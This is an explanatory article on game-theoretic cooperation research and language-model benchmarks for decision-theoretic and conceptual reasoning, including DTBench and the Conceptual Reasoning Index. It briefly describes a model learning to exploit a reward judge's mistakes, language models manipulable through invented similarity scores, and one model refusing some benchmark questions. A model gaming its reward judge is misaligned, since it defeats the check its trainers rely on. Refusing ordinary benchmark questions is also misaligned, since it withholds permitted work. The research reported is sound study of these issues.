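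The 2021 paper's example is a dispute between two countries over a desert. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use a similar dispute over a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the disputed part or the whole passage, including the other's waters, and can do so by sending its navy or making an announcement. Announcing a claim to the disputed part is always better than claiming the whole passage, so the first assumption rules out the larger claims. This game remains:

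| | Other announces | Other sends navy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You announce** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **You send navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country may expect to get 5 by sending its navy while the other backs down. No single plan they agree on can give both of them 5, because their payoffs never add up to more than 7.

They can instead play the game on paper first. Each secretly writes down "navy" or "announce", and they reveal their choices at the same time. They then carry out the plan they agreed on beforehand for that result.

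The plans can include the larger claims that neither country would make on its own. If both claim the whole passage and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. Doing this with probability two thirds, and the reverse with probability one third, gives average payoffs of 5 and 2. Other mixtures produce the rest of the new game, in which each payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2:

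| | Other writes "announce" | Other writes "navy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You write "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **You write "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the worst case, but their formula gives −4, and an equal mixture of peace and war over the disputed part achieves it.)

No payoff is lower than the one it replaces. By the second assumption, the countries will write down whatever they would have done in the original game, so they don't need to agree on who would have backed down, or even expect to reach an equilibrium.

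A milder war shrinks all the differences between payoffs by the same factor, so a country that maximises its expected payoff has no new reason to send the navy. A country that cares about something the payoffs don't include might behave differently.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding safe Pareto improvements is NP-complete under specific assumptions about how representatives play, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Their set-up requires each side to verify what the other's representative is trying to achieve.

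The paper game needs only promises that others can check afterwards, which a court or the risk to a country's reputation could enforce. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also proved that if the plans may include random mixtures, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable paper game exists. They also considered promises not to use certain options, for which the problem is again NP-complete.

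If the players can read each other's programs, they can build the improvement into the code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that compute what their default versions would do and, if the result would be wasteful, switch to an outcome that is better for everyone.

The same reasoning can help someone choosing which game other people will play. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) imagine choosing whether Alice and Bob play Chicken, a game like the navy dispute, or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. But for some pairs of games, assumptions about how the outcomes of different games are related imply that one game always turns out better. This could help compare rules for an auction or an institution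 when each set of rules has several equilibria.

Players can do more if they can make payments. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add an outside investor to a version of Chicken. The two payoffs add up to 6 unless both players dare, when each gets −9. The players write down their choices but promise to carry out a peaceful outcome whatever they wrote. If both wrote "dare", they also pay the investor 24, which leaves each with −9 as before. An investor who expects each player to dare one time in six would pay up to two thirds for this promise. At that price, split equally, each player gains a third whatever happens. This assumes that selling the promise doesn't change how they play.

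Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine options per player. Combining paper games with payments between the players produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did. But a game can have several safe Pareto improvements that favour different players, so the players have to agree on one, and payments tended to make agreement harder. If they can't agree, they play the original game. The problem of equilibrium selection therefore remains, but the players argue only over how to divide a gain.

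### Learning to cooperate with a copy

An AI may also have to learn how to play from its own rewards. Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent can work out every logical consequence of what it knows. This assumption leads to contradictions when two agents try to predict each other. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore proposes a standard of rationality that an agent with limited computing power can meet.

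In each round, the agent chooses an option and sees only the reward for that option. It considers many hypotheses, each an algorithm that recommends an option and predicts its reward. In the long run, the agent's own estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that keeps growing.

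An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of virtual money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. They also receive small allowances, so the agent eventually tests every hypothesis again, but these tests become too rare to affect its average reward. The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves.

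A more common standard for learning agents is regret minimisation. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by following the best available strategy if everything else had stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always causes regret, because defecting would have earned the agent 1 more if the other player had made the same move. Agents that minimise regret therefore learn to defect, even against exact copies of themselves.

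Oesterheld and colleagues count only rewards that the agent actually receives. Suppose an agent using the auction plays against a copy of itself, and a hypothesis wins the auction by recommending defection and promising a reward of 4. The same hypothesis wins the copy's auction, so both agents defect and get 1. The hypothesis loses money each time it wins this way, whereas if a hypothesis that recommends cooperation and promises 3 wins, both agents cooperate and get 3.

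These agents also learn to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and they avoid schemes like the box sale that exploits causal decision theorists. In simple Newcomb-like problems they mostly behave as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends, and they don't need to be told which correlations to expect. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and each agent aims only at its immediate reward.

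The general result for two such agents is another folk theorem. For any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves with a single fixed move, some pair of these agents will learn to play something arbitrarily close to it. The standard therefore allows cooperation but doesn't require it.

Oesterheld told Filan in 2023 that the agents in his experiments generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were fairly simple. Cooperation breaks down if a hypothesis can make its agent defect at times unrelated to what the other agent does, for instance based on a pixel that only its own agent can see. He was still unsure whether two agents would learn to cooperate unless someone carefully made their auctions exact copies.

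## Experiments with neural networks and language models

Separately built AI systems are more likely to be similar than identical. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein, Conitzer and others studied whether similarity is enough for cooperation. They proved some results about this kind of cooperation and then tried to get neural networks to learn it.

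### Cooperation between similar networks

In their model, two people each choose a policy to play a game for them. Before it moves, each policy receives a single number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, which is far less information than program equilibrium requires.

In the simplest version, the policies play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. Each person chooses only a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than the threshold. That number is the gap between the two people's thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both people choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate and each person gets 3.

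Suppose you lower your threshold to 0.9 so that your policy sometimes defects. The gap of 0.1 raises both numbers. Your policy now defects 20% of the time, which raises your average payoff by 0.2, but the other policy defects 10% of the time, which lowers it by 0.3. You end up with 2.9 instead of the 3 you would have got by leaving the threshold at 1. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because your choice of threshold causes the change in the other policy's behaviour.

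In other equilibria, both people choose the same lower threshold or both policies always defect. The players get equal payoffs in all of these, unlike in some of the equilibria between programs that read each other's code. Oesterheld and his co-authors proved that the best equilibrium also gives the players equal payoffs in other symmetric games where each player's move adds fixed amounts to the payoffs. The proof assumes a sensible measure of difference, for example one on which no policy counts as more similar to a given policy than its exact copy. With an arbitrary measure, unequal outcomes can also be equilibria.

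The networks played a harder version of the game, in which cooperating is itself complicated. Each move is a mathematical function. A move is more cooperative the closer it is to one target function, and less cooperative the closer it is to another. Full cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −5. Each network had about 9,000 adjustable parameters, very few by current standards.

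Training had two stages:

1. Each network practised separately against copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. It learned to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to move towards defection as the difference grew.
2. The two networks then took turns learning to respond better to each other, with each trying only to raise its own payoff.

Without the first stage, the networks almost always learned to defect, and their average payoff over 26 runs was −5.26. With it, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs were usually nearly equal. To check that the results were stable, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each trained network. In 25 of the 26 successful runs, none of the changes improved a network's payoff.

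Some cooperation survived even though each network trained selfishly in the second stage, but it depended on strong initial training. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage and quickly unlearned part of that cooperation in the second. Random networks are also a poor substitute for skilled opponents. A network that can tell a copy from a random network may still cooperate with a trained opponent that is too different from it, and in many games the best response to random play does badly against a competent player.

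The researchers also tried an existing method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which each agent takes into account how its own changes will affect what the other learns next. They tested 128 combinations of settings, with five runs each. Only six combinations led to partial cooperation in at least three of the five runs, so the researchers ran each of those another 20 times. The most successful combination ended in partial cooperation in 12 of the 20 runs, but the cooperation lasted through the final 5,000 of 30,000 training steps in only five of those 12. Successful combinations often failed when the random starting point was changed.

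### Language models and Newcomb-like problems

Language models can react to similarity without special training, because someone can tell them about it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Conitzer was a co-author.

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. When they were given similarity scores, six of them went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change happening by 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but went back to defecting at higher scores. Cooperation was also much harder to get with more than two players.

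The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the total for everyone. As the scores rose, it more often included the argument that a similar player would make the same choice, which is Hofstadter's superrationality. But Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were only random noise. This matters because cooperation in the 2023 model is an equilibrium only if the measure of difference is credible. Anyone who can invent a high score could exploit a language model that relies on it.

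Oesterheld had already started to measure how language models reason about such situations. On 16 December 2024 he announced *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which contains two kinds of question. Capability questions, such as what EDT recommends in a particular case, have a correct answer that people can agree on whichever decision theory they prefer. Attitude questions ask what the model itself would recommend, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and decision theorists disagree about the answers.

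This separation lets researchers check whether models that understand the subject better also favour a particular theory. Kundu and colleagues report that they do, and credit Oesterheld and his co-authors with first finding that more capable models lean towards EDT. Anthropic found the same correlation in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation does not establish that better reasoning leads to EDT, because more capable models also differ in their training data and methods.

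The dataset has since become DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark. It has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Cooper checked all the capability answers independently. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, all but about eight, so researchers can no longer use these questions to tell the best models apart.

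The attitude questions are harder to interpret. Cooper looked at the ones where Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. In 13 of them, EDT and functional decision theory recommend the same thing, so a preference for functional decision theory can't explain the model's answers. One was similar to the smoking case. Cooper thinks EDT recommends the equivalent of smoking there, for much the same reason Oesterheld gave in 2017, but the model chose to abstain.

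Cooper left out another 16 answers because the questions don't measure attitudes cleanly. One example appears in the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about the model's documentation. A programmer asks an AI assistant whether her learning program will behave as she wants, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 said all four times that the assistant need not warn her. This counts as the CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT could say the same.

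### The case for improving conceptual reasoning

Decision theory is one of many subjects on which people may come to rely on AI advice they can't check. In his call for MATS fellows, Oesterheld also mentions the questions of how very persuasive models should behave and how to think about acausal cooperation. He thinks many of these questions are urgent and that early answers will shape what happens later. He wants to measure models' views on acausal interactions, and some of his projects would also try to influence how AI systems reason about them.

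Cooper and colleagues also make an argument about timing in their announcement of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Once AI can do expert-level work on reducing AI risk, it might produce far more of that work than people do unaided, so it could matter a great deal whether AI becomes good at this work before or after it becomes dangerous. In the forum version of the announcement, Cooper adds that there is no obvious comparison for AI that is more capable than any human, and that people might have to get some things right the first time, without much help from trial and error.

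Progress is hard to measure on questions without known answers, so Oesterheld's team decided to measure how well models judge arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is hard to say whether utilitarianism is correct, but easier to say whether an objection to it is any good. For example, the objection that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of welfare is serious for some versions of the theory, but nearly irrelevant to someone who has said they are discussing only finite cases.

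The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset consists of texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. Each critique is rated from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including how central the attacked claim is, how strong the attack is, whether the critique is correct and clear, and how good it is overall.

One of the texts is an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from two plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a bad objection because the premise is only about what she believes. Three raters each gave this critique an overall score of 0 or 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters much preferred a critique of the second premise, which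 implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The team first offered LMCA to other researchers in November 2025. The announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, called it "half-baked" and said only a small minority of the critiques were about AI safety or decision theory. The team had rated over 1,000 critiques and was willing to share about half of them. By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings, and became the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI).

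A second part, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, if one instance of the model estimates the probability of A and another estimates the probability that A and B are both true, the second estimate shouldn't be higher than the first. AI models wrote almost 14,000 constraints of this sort, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked themselves. The third part is the capability questions from DTBench.

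| Part | What it tests | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Judging arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Consistency | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Reasoning about Newcomb-like problems | 20% | 100 |

A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. Epoch AI describes the LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Expert ratings contain noise that no model could predict, so the team expects even an ideal judge to score only about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

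On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5 outscored Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but not on this one, which suggests that the index measures something slightly different from general ability. Fable 5 refused some of the questions, and the team used Opus 5's answers for those. The team adds new models to its website as companies release them. Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, so the record is probably higher by now, and the team loosely expected the best models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

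That steady rise counts somewhat against the idea that ordinary training neglects conceptual reasoning. In an early test from 2025, Cooper and colleagues had also found that more capable models judged arguments better. But letting those models reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess was that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to judging arguments. Ordinary progress clearly helps, so the case for separate work depends on whether that work can make the improvement come sooner.

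### How far to trust the scores

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA, so a high score largely means agreeing with one person. The team tested how much this matters using the 2025 version, in which Cooper and Oesterheld had both rated 209 critiques. They measured disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of ratings, with half the weight on the overall score. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139, while those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.208. Nguyen and Kastner were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

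In another test, four to six people rated the same 52 critiques independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Their first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. Most of the others had arisen because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs. The raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right.

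This is good evidence that the ratings aren't just Cooper's personal taste. But the four main raters work on the same team, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Their intuitions affected some ratings, especially when a critique relied on an imagined example. It would be useful to see how closely philosophers unconnected to the project agree with them.

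A model could also score fairly well just by recognising writing style, because most of the AI-written critiques are weak and most of the long ones written by the team are strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines this problem in Qwen 3.6-27B, a model small enough for the researchers to retrain. Before training, it gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the AI-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of the equally bad human-written ones. After training on the expert ratings, it gave none of them such a high score.

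The trained model was still better than the original when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just memorised the wording, though it could be using other superficial clues that remain after rewording. In a longer training run on only 262 critiques, its ranking error on new critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053. This suggests that a fairly small number of careful ratings can improve a model's judgement a lot, which is encouraging for Oesterheld's plan to make models better at conceptual reasoning.

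A model can do well on ACCoRD with answers that are consistent but wrong. For example, it satisfies the constraint described above if it gives a false claim a probability of 90% and the same claim combined with another a probability of 80%. Answering 50% to everything would also satisfy it. The team claims only that inconsistent answers on a subject are a reason to distrust a model's reasoning about it.

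Someone who can recognise a good argument can't necessarily come up with one, and research needs people or models that can do both. The index currently tests only the first skill, as does *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses a version of LMCA with 763 critiques as one of its tests. To test the second skill, Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique and another rate it after seeing the expert ratings of other critiques of the same text. They say the second model's ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add them to the index.

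*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes, as the next step, using the same kind of judge to provide rewards for training models to argue better, but warns that a model may instead learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The untrained Qwen model gave high scores to bad AI-written critiques, which shows how easily that could happen.
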